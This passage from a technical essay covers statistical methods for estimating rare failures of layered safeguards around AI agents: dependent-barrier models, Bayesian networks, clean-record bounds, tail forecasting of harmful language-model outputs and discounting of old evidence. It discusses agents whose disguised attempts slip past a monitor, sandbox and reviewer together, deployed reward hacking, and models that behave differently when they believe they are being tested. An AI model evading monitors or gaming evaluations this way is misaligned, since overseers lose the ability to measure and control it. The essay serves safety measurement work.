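This is nearly 11 times the figure that assumes independence. With 20 attempts a month, the company should expect about 0.21 harmful events a month instead of the 0.02 it planned for.

Counting failures in sequence gives some protection against wrongly assuming that the monitor and sandbox fail independently. The company updates the sandbox's failure probability only on attempts that the monitor missed, so if those attempts are unusually hard to contain, the company will eventually see it in the counts. In the invented month, the sandbox failed on two of six such attempts. If its true failure rate were 10%, it would fail on at least two of six about 11% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of dependence.

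The prior is harder to fix. If the company got its 10% from testing the sandbox alone, six observations won't correct it much. Because each estimate is updated separately, a month of frequent monitor failures also has no effect on the estimate for the reviewer, even if the two share a weakness.

When analysts know what the barriers share, they can put the shared cause into the model, as Ayoub and colleagues do with the factor β for reactor pumps. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) gives an exact method for barriers that share components. Analysts go through each possible state s of the shared components, calculate the chance that each barrier fails in that state, and add up the results:

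P(A and B fail) = Σ P(s) × P(A fails | s) × P(B fails | s).

The multiplication is valid within each state if s includes everything that links the two barriers. The disguise calculation has this form, with "disguised" and "not disguised" as the two states.

Copulas are useful when analysts suspect a link but can't identify its cause. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one, with a setting for how strongly they move together. Kalantarnia credits Yi and Bier (1998) with a method that combines copulas and precursor data for nuclear plants. In one simple type, the Cuadras-Augé copula, the chance that two barriers with failure probabilities p and q both fail is:

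P(both fail) = min(p, q)^θ × (p × q)^(1 − θ).

At θ = 0 the barriers fail independently, and at θ = 1 they fail together as often as their individual failure probabilities allow. For the monitor and the sandbox, the chance that both fail is 0.5% at θ = 0, 1.6% at θ = 0.5 and 5% at θ = 1. Analysts can also apply a copula to their uncertainty about the failure probabilities, so that a month with many monitor failures raises the estimate for the sandbox too. θ is hard to choose because the best evidence for it comes from events in which several barriers failed, and a safe system has very few of those.

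### From a bow-tie to a Bayesian network

A bow-tie diagram has a central event, such as a gas leak, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of what could follow on the right.

*ReSonAte* (2021) describes a framework that uses bow-tie diagrams to calculate the risk of autonomous systems while they run. Each barrier's failure probability can vary with the system's current state, so the risk estimate can respond to changing conditions. But the calculation assumes that barriers share no failure modes and that how well one barrier works doesn't depend on what happened at the others.

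Khakzad Rostami (2012), in *Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches*, criticises conventional bow-ties for being static and for leaving out conditional dependence. His thesis, which Faisal Khan supervised, converts them into Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of the variables that point to it. The conversion works roughly like this:

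1. Each basic cause in the fault tree becomes a node and keeps its prior probability.
2. Each logic gate becomes a node whose table reproduces the gate. If a leak requires two failures, for example, the table has a probability of one when both have happened and zero otherwise.
3. The central event becomes a node, and so does each barrier, with the two states "works" and "fails".
4. A final node lists the consequences, and its table matches each combination of events to an outcome. In a simple example from the thesis, the outcome depends on whether gasoline escapes and whether it ignites.
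5. Analysts add arrows for any dependence that the bow-tie left out, such as an arrow from a shared cause to each barrier it affects.

Without the added arrows, the network gives the same probabilities as the bow-tie. With them, evidence about one barrier changes the estimate for another. In the invented example, a "disguise" node would have arrows to the monitor, the sandbox and the reviewer, and the probabilities would change as an attempt progressed:

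| What has happened so far | Chance that the attempt is disguised | Chance that the reviewer will miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes an attempt | 1% | 20% |
| The monitor misses it | 20% | 35% |
| The sandbox fails as well | 73% | 78% |

If the barriers were independent, the last column would stay at 20%. With a disguise this effective, an attempt that got past the monitor and the sandbox would have a conditional accident probability almost four times as high as the company thought. The two attempts that the reviewer stopped are evidence against such a disguise, because the reviewer would have missed most attempts that got that far.

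The table uses a network to interpret one event, but analysts can also update the network's probabilities from accumulated precursor counts. Khakzad Rostami does this for deepwater drilling, using precursors from five weeks of operation to revise the probability of a blowout. The sequence leading to a blowout starts with a "kick", an unwanted flow of fluid into the well. One failure that contributes to kicks shares a cause with a failure in detecting them, so a kick is more likely when the crew is less able to notice it. In the same thesis, a model of a sugar-dust explosion makes the probabilities of some causes depend on physical conditions, including air velocity and conveyor belt speed, so the risk estimate can rise before any precursor has occurred.

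The main drawback is that a network includes only the dependencies that someone thought to draw. It also needs more data than a bow-tie, because every two-state variable that points to a node doubles the number of cases in that node's table. A company with a few dozen near misses could justify one or two added arrows, but probably not ten.

### Bhopal, Texas City and hindsight

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, releasing toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The plant had a long record of smaller leaks. According to the Wikipedia article *Bhopal disaster*, a phosgene leak in January 1982 put 24 workers in hospital, methyl isocyanate leaked that February and October, and several chemicals leaked in 1983 and 1984. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience*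 (2012) notes that the plant had also moved critical refrigeration away from the storage system, so that barrier was missing on the night.

In *Operational risk assessment*, Yang, Khan and Amyotte (2015) applied a precursor-based Bayesian network to the Bhopal disaster. They combined its probabilities with loss functions, which convert the severity of an outcome into a cost, to produce a risk profile that analysts can update as operating data arrive. They say the case shows that the approach is applicable and effective.

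The 2015 reconstruction is reasonable evidence that the approach can be applied. As evidence that the approach works, it has the same weakness as other reconstructions of well-known disasters, because by 2015 everyone knew which tank, chemical and safeguards mattered. An analyst in 1984 would have had to pick them out from everything else that could go wrong at the plant, and decide which of the many leaks belonged to the same accident sequence. If a modeller makes these choices after the accident, the risk curve is almost certain to rise.

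Kalantarnia's study of the Texas City refinery has the same weakness, but it includes enough detail to show how that weakness affects the results. On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit when faulty level readings led them to overfill a tower. Flammable liquid erupted from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The thesis uses the accident scenario from the official investigation. Its precursors are six releases and two fires between February 1994 and March 2004, along with process shutdowns. It leaves out smaller process upsets because there were no data on them.

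The estimated probability of a release rose from about 0.03% to 1% over 11 years, and the expected loss, at $10 million per release, rose from $2,590 to $96,600. Kalantarnia fitted a straight line to the yearly estimates, which gave a 0.9% chance of a release in the twelfth year. She also added up estimates from earlier years to get a total of just over 3%, and concluded that the accident was predictable.

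A simple count would have given a much higher estimate than the model's 0.9%. Eight releases or fires in 11 years is about 0.73 a year, or a roughly 50% chance of at least one more in the next year. By that standard, the model's estimate was more than fifty times too low. The likely reasons are the ones that affected the separator: heavy priors, which diluted the strong evidence in the plant's records, and a long chain of failure probabilities multiplied together as if they were independent. Even a correct forecast of a release would not have predicted the disaster, because earlier releases had dispersed or burned without killing anyone. To predict it, the tree would also have needed branches for ignition and for people being nearby.

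The thesis's nuclear validation is circular. Pressurised-water reactors in the data lost outside power twice in 1993. Kalantarnia adds those two events to a Gamma(0.5, 0.2) prior and forecasts 2.5 / 1.2 = 2.08 events for the next year. She then says that the forecast matches the two events reported, but those are the same events she used to make it.

Her offshore data allow a fairer test, which compares each year's forecast with what happened the following year. The forecasts for the separator, a gas compressor and a flash drum (a vessel that separates vapour from liquid) add up to about nine initiating events over years two to five, but the data contain 14. With numbers this small, the shortfall could be due to chance. An expert supplied the accident precursor counts here too.

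## What can be inferred when failures are few or absent?

Estimates based on precursors are weakest for the last barriers, because few events reach them. Some systems also run for months without anyone noticing a failure. A clean record is still evidence, and its strength can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

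(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent that completes 3,000 tasks without a failure therefore has an upper bound of one failure in 1,000. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that a 95% confidence bound on the failure rate means a system with a rate above the bound would produce a record this clean at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because an analyst needs a prior to get a probability for the rate itself.

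The best-known use of this arithmetic is Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study of how far self-driving cars must travel to prove that they are safe. American roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, according to RAND, the research organisation that published the study. That is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse, it would have to cover:

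3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes far more driving, about 5 billion miles, during which about 43 deaths would be expected. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need ways to demonstrate safety besides test driving.

### What driverless mileage now supports

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, is now close to the smaller figure. Its March 2026 update covers more than 220 million driverless miles, and the fleet adds over 4 million miles a week, according to the newsletter EVwire. Even if nobody had died in that distance, the upper bound would be 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, still above the human rate of 1.09. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

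The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. Over 220 million miles, the benchmark implies about 46 such crashes, while Waymo's rounded rate implies no more than three. If there were three, the upper bound on Waymo's rate would be 0.035 per million miles, a sixth of the benchmark.

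These are the company's own figures, and the comparison depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers in San Francisco is 0.39 per million miles, nearly four times the rate for Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor comparison for a fleet that drives mostly in cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) compares rates separately for eleven types of crash, over 56.7 million miles.

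The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also provides an independent count in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated cars were serious enough that a human driver would probably have reported them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. With 64 events, the 95% range is roughly 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles.

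We can reasonably conclude that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable roads. They probably cause fewer deaths too, but we infer this from injury crashes, which are more common than deaths, and can't yet confirm it from the death count.

### Clean tests of language models

A language model can complete 275 million tasks much faster than a fleet can drive 275 million miles, but the rule of three is harder to apply to the model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists several reasons, three of which can change the result substantially.

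**Trials are not independent.** Requests in one conversation share a history, a user and often a subject. Survey statisticians correct for this clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. If 3,000 clean tasks came from 100 conversations of 30 tasks each, with a correlation of 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 441 independent tasks. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 0.7% instead of 0.1%.

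**The mix of tasks differs between users.** Zhao cites an evaluation where GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose tasks were 90% like the first test and 10% like the second would see errors on about 13% of them, and a user with the opposite mix would see errors on about 41%.

The people or models that check answers miss some failures. If they notice only 60% of them, a record of n tasks with no detected failures gives an upper bound of 5/n on the failure rate.

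A larger sample doesn't fix any of these problems. Ten million tasks from the wrong mix of users would give a very precise estimate of the wrong failure rate. The evidence also loses some of its value when the developer changes the model.

### Pooling related systems

Hierarchical Bayes supplements one system's sparse record with the records of similar systems. Each system has its own failure rate, and analysts assume that these rates come from a common distribution. They use all the records to estimate that distribution, which serves as the prior for each system. The spread of the common distribution is also unknown, so analysts give it a prior too.

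*Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (Yang, Khan and Lye, 2013) used this approach to estimate how often oil spills occur. Yang, Khan and colleagues thought earlier work with precursors had neglected the consequences of accidents, so *Risk assessment of rare events* (2015) extended the approach to cover them and applied it to an offshore blowout. One drilling rig will probably never have a blowout, so its own record contains almost nothing to count. But many rigs together have a good number of kicks, leaks and failures of the blowout preventer (the valves that seal a well in an emergency). Analysts can make an estimate from this pooled data, then update it with the record of the rig they are studying.

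In an invented example, rigs average 0.1 kicks per well. One rig has drilled ten wells without a kick, and another has had four kicks in ten wells. The estimates depend on how much rigs differ from each other:

| Record over ten wells | Rate from that record alone | Estimate if rigs are similar: Gamma(4, 40) | Estimate if rigs vary widely: Gamma(1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No kicks | 0 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
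| Four kicks | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The first rig's estimate is no longer zero. If the blowout preventer fails on 1% of kicks and nothing else could stop the blowout, the rig's blowout risk is about 0.08% per well when rigs are similar.

The second row is more worrying because, if four kicks in ten wells reflects a badly trained crew, pooling makes the rig look less than half as dangerous as it is. This adjustment is appropriate if the rigs are alike, but a handful of rigs provides little evidence of how alike they are, so the result depends heavily on the prior for the spread between rigs. Pooling also doesn't help predict failures from causes that the shared data omit. For example, no number of kick records would help predict a blowout caused by a ship striking a finished wellhead.

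Zhao suggests pooling data to make estimates more stable for small groups of a language model's users. Pooling across AI products is harder to justify when they all run on the same model. Ten such products may share a weakness and fail on the same day, so their records contain less information than those of ten separate rigs.

### Taking the worst prior

When there are no failures, the prior can determine most of the answer, and analysts rarely know enough to defend a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues, requires the analyst to state only a few beliefs, each supported by evidence. It then uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable conclusion.

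Zhao and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars. Suppose the developer aims for a death rate ε that is 100 times better than the human rate p, and has confidence θ, before any road testing, that the cars meet this goal. If there are no deaths, the worst prior has just two points. All the confidence sits exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. All the doubt sits just above p, where the cars are worse than human drivers by the smallest possible amount and so are hardest to tell apart from acceptable ones. After n miles without a death:

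P(rate ≤ p) ≈ θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Setting this probability to 95% and solving for n gives:

n = ln[19(1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε).

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 1% | 699 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 90% and 10%, and the others follow from the formula. A developer that starts with 50% confidence needs almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. One that starts with 95% needs no road testing, because it already has the confidence that testing was meant to provide. The method is conservative about everything except the beliefs the analyst puts in, so a regulator should devote most of its effort to checking the evidence for θ.

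A strong prior can lose its advantage once there are deaths. With 43 deaths, the standard calculation needs about 5 billion miles to support a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. The conservative method needs 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the cars meet the goal of being 100 times safer than people. Forty-three deaths are hard to reconcile with that goal, and the stated beliefs give no support to any rate between the goal and the 20% claim, so the worst-case prior assigns those rates no probability.

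**A belief that the system is fault-free.** Some engineers go further and claim that a system may have no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. This belief has a large effect on forecasts. Suppose an agent has completed n = 10,000 tasks without a failure, and the analyst's only stated belief is a probability θ that the agent is fault-free. If it is not, it has some unknown failure rate x. The chance that it will complete the next m tasks without a failure is at least the smallest value, over all x, of:

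[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^(n + m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^n].

| Belief that the agent is fault-free | Guaranteed chance of no failure in the next 10,000 tasks | In the next million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 48% | 11% |
| 50% | 83% | 52% |
| 90% | 97% | 91% |

Over the next million tasks, the guarantee is barely higher than the initial belief, so the 10,000 clean tasks add almost nothing. Without that initial belief there is no guarantee, because the permitted priors then include some that put all their probability on a high failure rate.

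An engineer might be able to defend this belief for a simple device. Zhao and colleagues have in mind safety subsystems that perform a simple task, such as stopping a car, and contain no machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional means. A sandbox that blocks all network traffic might qualify as such a subsystem, but a language model almost certainly does not.

A model that passes a test of one answer per request can still have faults that ordinary users will find. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 random samples per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. Some of this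 increase may be judging error, since a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. But judging error doesn't explain why rewording one request raised Phi-4's chance of answering harmfully from about one in a million to 19%.

The conservative method uses the worst prior, but which prior is worst depends on the question. The worst prior for the probability of meeting a bound may be optimistic about the expected failure rate, so analysts cannot reuse it there. Poor records can also mislead analysts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor whose log records its errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. The paper finds that such data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to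 use them conservatively. A company with an AI monitor should therefore log the type of each error from the start.

Salako and Muhammad describe how Bishop and colleagues have also used the method to plan staged releases. A developer starts with little exposure, while the guarantee is weak, and increases exposure as safe operation accumulates. This seems a better use of the method than trying to prove safety before release.

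### From near-crashes to crashes

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a set of data. Traffic engineers use it when they have many near-crashes and few crashes. They need a number that shows how close each encounter came to a crash, and a common choice is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction:

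time to collision = gap / closing speed.

A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. At zero, the cars collide. Engineers record the lowest value in each encounter, keep the encounters below some threshold, and fit a curve to how far below it they fall. The theory says that, for a strict enough threshold, the curve should be close to a generalised Pareto distribution:

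P(at least y below the threshold) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ makes extreme values more likely, while a negative ξ puts an upper limit on the values.

Suppose cameras at a junction record 200 encounters a month below 1.5 seconds, and these fall 0.2 seconds below the threshold on average. A crash is an encounter that falls the full 1.5 seconds. With the average held at 0.2 seconds, the forecast is:

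| Shape ξ | Chance that a near-crash becomes a crash | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | Never |
| −0.1 | 1 in 94,000 | One in 39 years |
| 0 | 1 in 1,800 | 1.3 a year |
| 0.1 | 1 in 430 | 5.6 a year |

With 200 observations, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so a month of data is barely enough to distinguish the second row from the last row. Hundreds of near-crashes give a good estimate of how often moderately close encounters occur, but the crash forecast depends on the shape of the curve where there is no data.

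To validate such a model, engineers compare its forecast with crash records not used to fit it. If the forecast is 1.3 crashes a year and the police recorded nine in three years, the forecast is probably too low, because a true rate of 1.3 would produce nine or more only about 2% of the time. Five recorded crashes in those three years would fit the forecast, but that agreement is weaker evidence, because five crashes would also fit any true rate from about 0.5 to 3.9 a year. A convincing validation needs data from many junctions, and the model should at least rank the dangerous ones above the safe ones.

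The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near-crashes. Many near-crashes involve a driver who notices the danger late and brakes hard. If the worst crashes involve drivers who have fallen asleep and never brake, those crashes follow a different distribution. Zhao and colleagues make a related objection to basing safety decisions on the trend in disengagements, when a human takes over from a self-driving car. The claim that minor and major accidents occur in a fixed ratio relies on a similar assumption.

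### From small tests to deployment scale

An AI agent has no obvious equivalent of time to collision. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for language models, the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour on any one submission. A query that a model refuses every time in a short test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, so the measure shows how close the model is to failing even when no failure has occurred.

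The method works as follows:

1. Take a test set of perhaps 1,000 queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to find the worst query to expect among, say, 100,000.

Extreme value theory predicts this straight line for a broad class of distributions. The line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. Two more tenfold increases shrink it to 4.17 and then 3.47, so the worst query in 100,000 should have a probability of about 10^(−3.47), or one in 3,000.

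Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

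Those figures are encouraging, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer can't tell in advance which kind of forecast it has. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but is a poor proxy for the probability that a model gives harmful help in any form. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its predictions of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

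The largest extrapolation was about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues believe the method could extend to the billions of queries that deployed models receive, but they did not test this or what happens if users start asking different things. They also suggest using the method after release, tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a live measure of how close the model is to the behaviour. This is probably the closest thing in AI to a direct measurement of a safety margin.

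In a 2026 follow-up, Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed sentence. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the altered one. If 500 samples contain five harmful answers, and each was 100 times less likely from the original, the estimate is 5 × 0.01 / 500, or one in 10,000. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, but it requires access to the model's weights.

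Angell and colleagues' forecasts for new queries matched the results well, but their test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set. Angell's team made 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and split the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the forecast set also had rewordings in the set used to make the forecast. The forecast set was also only a little over twice as large as the other set.

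Two other methods concentrate testing on the inputs most likely to cause failures and then correct for that selection. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports relative standard errors of about 1% for error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of more common ones, each a little more severe, and multiply their conditional probabilities. Their method needs as few as 200 queries and no access to a model's internals. But the prompts come from a mathematical construction instead of from users, and the researchers warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

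The best check of forecasts against real use comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. After release, they compared these counts with what users actually received. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The worst was for a kind of reward hacking, in which a model exploits its training signal instead of doing what its developers intended. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

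Most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially in the tools the model could use. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer with access to real traffic may therefore gain more from copying the tools accurately than from improving the statistical model. The approach still can't measure very rare events. The study's threshold for detecting a new behaviour was about 0.003%, the same as the rule-of-three bound after 100,000 conversations without a case.

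### When the accident has a different cause

All four methods make the observed events more informative about accidents that happen in the same way. They provide little or no information about other accidents, to which the rule of three still applies.

Suppose agents have completed 10 million tasks without an accident, and a well-fitted tail for the known failures predicts one accident per 100 million tasks. The clean record alone rules out accidents from unknown causes only at rates above three per 10 million tasks, which is 30 times the predicted rate. Better data on the known failures would not lower that limit. To lower it, the developer needs either more tasks without an accident or a good argument from the system's design that unknown causes are rarer. For example, the agent might run in a sandbox that would contain it whatever it tried to do.

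Failures can also be absent from tests of language models for a reason that doesn't apply to cars or oil rigs. Williams and colleagues point out that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result. If a model misbehaves only when it believes it isn't being tested, its elicitation probabilities in the test set could all be close to zero, and the fitted line would forecast safety at any scale. Replaying real conversations reduces this problem, because models took the replays for tests about as rarely as they took real traffic for tests. But replaying does not cover a model that acts on some rarer signal, which might not appear in the replayed conversations.

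## How much does past evidence count after the system changes?

The updating rules assume that old and new observations are alike, and a new model or a changed monitor can break that assumption. If analysts keep adding counts as before, the estimate lags behind the change, most of all for systems with long records.

### Why a good record hides a bad month

Bayesian updating in effect averages the old rate and the new one. With N observations before the change and n after it:

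expected estimate = (N × old rate + n × new rate) / (N + n).

An estimate that pools all attempts gets halfway to the new rate only when there have been as many attempts after the change as before it. Suppose a monitor has missed 20 of 2,000 attempts, or 1%, and an update then raises its miss rate to 20%. It misses about 20 of the next 100 attempts, when the old rate would predict one. The pooled estimate is 40 misses in 2,100 attempts, or 1.9%, with a 95% range of roughly 1.4% to 2.6%. The true rate is far outside that range because the calculation gives the 2,000 outdated observations the same weight per attempt as the new ones.

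### Four ways to let old evidence fade

In the three-barrier example, the monitor's miss rate had a Beta(7, 53) posterior after one month, with a mean of 11.7%. Suppose the company then updates the agent's model, and the monitor misses four of the next ten attempts. Ordinary updating gives Beta(11, 59), with a mean of 15.7%.

The crudest remedy is a moving window, which keeps the latest observations and drops the rest. In this example, a window of ten attempts holds only the new data, so the estimate jumps to 40%. A failure counts fully until it leaves the window and then not at all, so the estimate can fall even when the monitor behaves as usual. Windows also work poorly for rare events, because most windows will contain no events.

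Discounting keeps the old data but gives them less weight. In a power prior, analysts raise the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ original prior × (likelihood of old data)^w × likelihood of new data.

For a beta distribution, this multiplies the old counts by w. A simpler version multiplies both parameters of the old posterior by w. With w = 0.5, Beta(7, 53) becomes Beta(3.5, 26.5), and the ten new attempts update it to Beta(7.5, 32.5), with a mean of about 19%.

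The strict power prior gives a noticeably different answer because it halves the weight of the six misses in 40 attempts but leaves the original Beta(1, 19) prior at full strength. The result is Beta(8, 42), with a mean of 16%, barely higher than with no discounting. The optimistic original prior keeps the estimate low, so a company that discounts its old data should usually discount that prior too.

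Analysts can also discount old evidence at regular intervals. Each month, they multiply all earlier counts by a forgetting factor λ. With m new attempts a month, the total evidence levels off at m / (1 − λ) attempts. With 30 attempts a month and λ = 0.5, that is 60 attempts, however long the monitor has been running. By the rule of three, 60 attempts without a miss give an upper bound of 5% on the miss rate, so a company that discounts evidence this fast could never show that its monitor misses fewer than one attempt in 20.

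With a change-point model, analysts estimate whether the rate changed and, if so, when. If the company logs its updates, there may be only one date to check. Suppose the analysts believe that one update in five changes the monitor's performance, and that after such a change any miss rate is equally likely. Four misses in ten had a probability of 2.5% under the old posterior and 9.1% under the new-rate assumption. Bayes' rule raises the chance of a change from 20% to 48%, and the estimate averages the two cases:

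0.48 × 41.7% + 0.52 × 15.7% ≈ 28%.

One miss in ten would instead have lowered the chance of a change to 6%. If a supplier replaces a model without telling its customers, the customers have to repeat the calculation for every possible replacement date, which takes more data.

State-space models suit gradual change. They contain one equation for how a hidden rate drifts and another for how the observations depend on it. A simple version, the Kalman filter, updates the estimate like this:

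new estimate = old estimate + K × (observed rate − old estimate), with K = V / (V + R).

V is the variance of the old estimate plus the variance from drift since then, and R is the sampling variance of the new data, here 0.0103. The old posterior has a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. If the miss rate typically drifts by 5 points a month, V is 0.0042. The new data then get a weight K = V/(V + R) of 0.29, and the estimate rises from 11.7% to 20%. After six months with no attempts, the estimate would still be 11.7%, but its standard deviation would have grown from 4 to 13 points.

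The table compares the methods. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate after ten new attempts if the update left the true miss rate at 11.7%.

| Method | Estimate after four misses in ten | Random scatter if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 16% | 1.5 points |
| Old posterior at half weight | 19% | 2.5 points |
| State-space model, drift of 5 points a month | 20% | 2.9 points |
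| Change-point model, one update in five | 28% | 3.6 points |
| Window of ten attempts | 40% | 10.2 points |

Every method that responds faster to a real change also produces a noisier estimate when nothing has changed. If the company tracks many barriers, some estimates will rise each month by chance, so it needs a separate rule, with a known false alarm rate, for deciding which increases to act on.

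For an AI system with a good log of updates, a change-point model seems the best starting point. The log doesn't record changes in how users and attackers behave, so it is sensible to let the model drift between updates as well. The estimate still depends heavily on the model's settings. If the analysts had assumed that half of all updates change the monitor's performance, the same four misses would have given an estimate of 36%. A new company has too few past updates to know which assumption is right, so it should report the estimate under several.

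### A state-space model for AI systems

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a state-space model that also estimates where a risk comes from. One fast-changing hidden state represents the AI system's interactions with its surroundings, and three slow-changing ones represent the risks from its data, hardware and model. The difference in speed is meant to separate a temporary disturbance from a lasting problem. In a simple version, a state's correlation with its own value k steps earlier is α^k. After ten steps, the correlation is about 0.001 if α = 0.5 and about 0.9 if α = 0.99.

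In each cycle, CENTRY predicts the monitored system's next interaction, measures how improbable the actual one was, infers which hidden risks might explain the difference, and updates its own parameters. It can then restrict the data, hardware or model that the system uses. CENTRY observes only the system's inputs and outputs.

Banerjee and Raju's example is an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines:

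1. The assistant normally gives cautious answers, and the model gives a confident answer with no source a probability of 4%.
2. The assistant gives one, telling a clinician that two drugs need no special review. The surprise is −ln(0.04) = 3.22, above a threshold of 2.5.
3. CENTRY rates the data risk at 0.977, the hardware risk at 0.011 and the model risk at 0.036. Each rating is the probability that the hidden state is above zero.
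4. The data rating exceeds its limit of 0.3, so CENTRY disables a source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer.
5. The predicted data rating falls to 0.02.

The fall from 0.977 to 0.02 is not evidence for or against the method, because Banerjee and Raju chose the numbers to illustrate the steps. In their example, the next hidden state is 0.3 times the current one, minus 0.55 for the assumed benefit of the intervention, plus noise. Without that benefit, the predicted rating would be about 0.78, still far above the limit. The ratings are also not probabilities of harm.

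Nobody has shown that CENTRY works on a real deployed system. Banerjee and Raju say they have not validated it experimentally on large AI systems or benchmark datasets. Their proofs, including one that the effect of a bad starting prior shrinks by a constant factor at each step, rely on conditions that a developer would have to check.

The hardest of these conditions to meet is probably that data, hardware and model problems affect the system's behaviour in distinguishable ways. A confident answer without a source could come from a bad document or a badly trained model, and one answer rarely shows which. CENTRY also has no separate component for human oversight or external tools, which include many of an agent's barriers. For now, a company would learn more by estimating a simple drifting rate for each barrier.

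### Can an old version's record support a new one?

If every update reset the evidence to zero, developers who release often would never accumulate much. They can instead argue that the new version's failure rate is below some limit because the old version's record shows that its rate is below that limit and the new version is no worse.

The premise that the new version is no worse needs its own probability. Let c be the confidence that the old version meets the limit, and φ the confidence that the new version is no worse, both after seeing the old version's record. In the worst case the two doubts add up:

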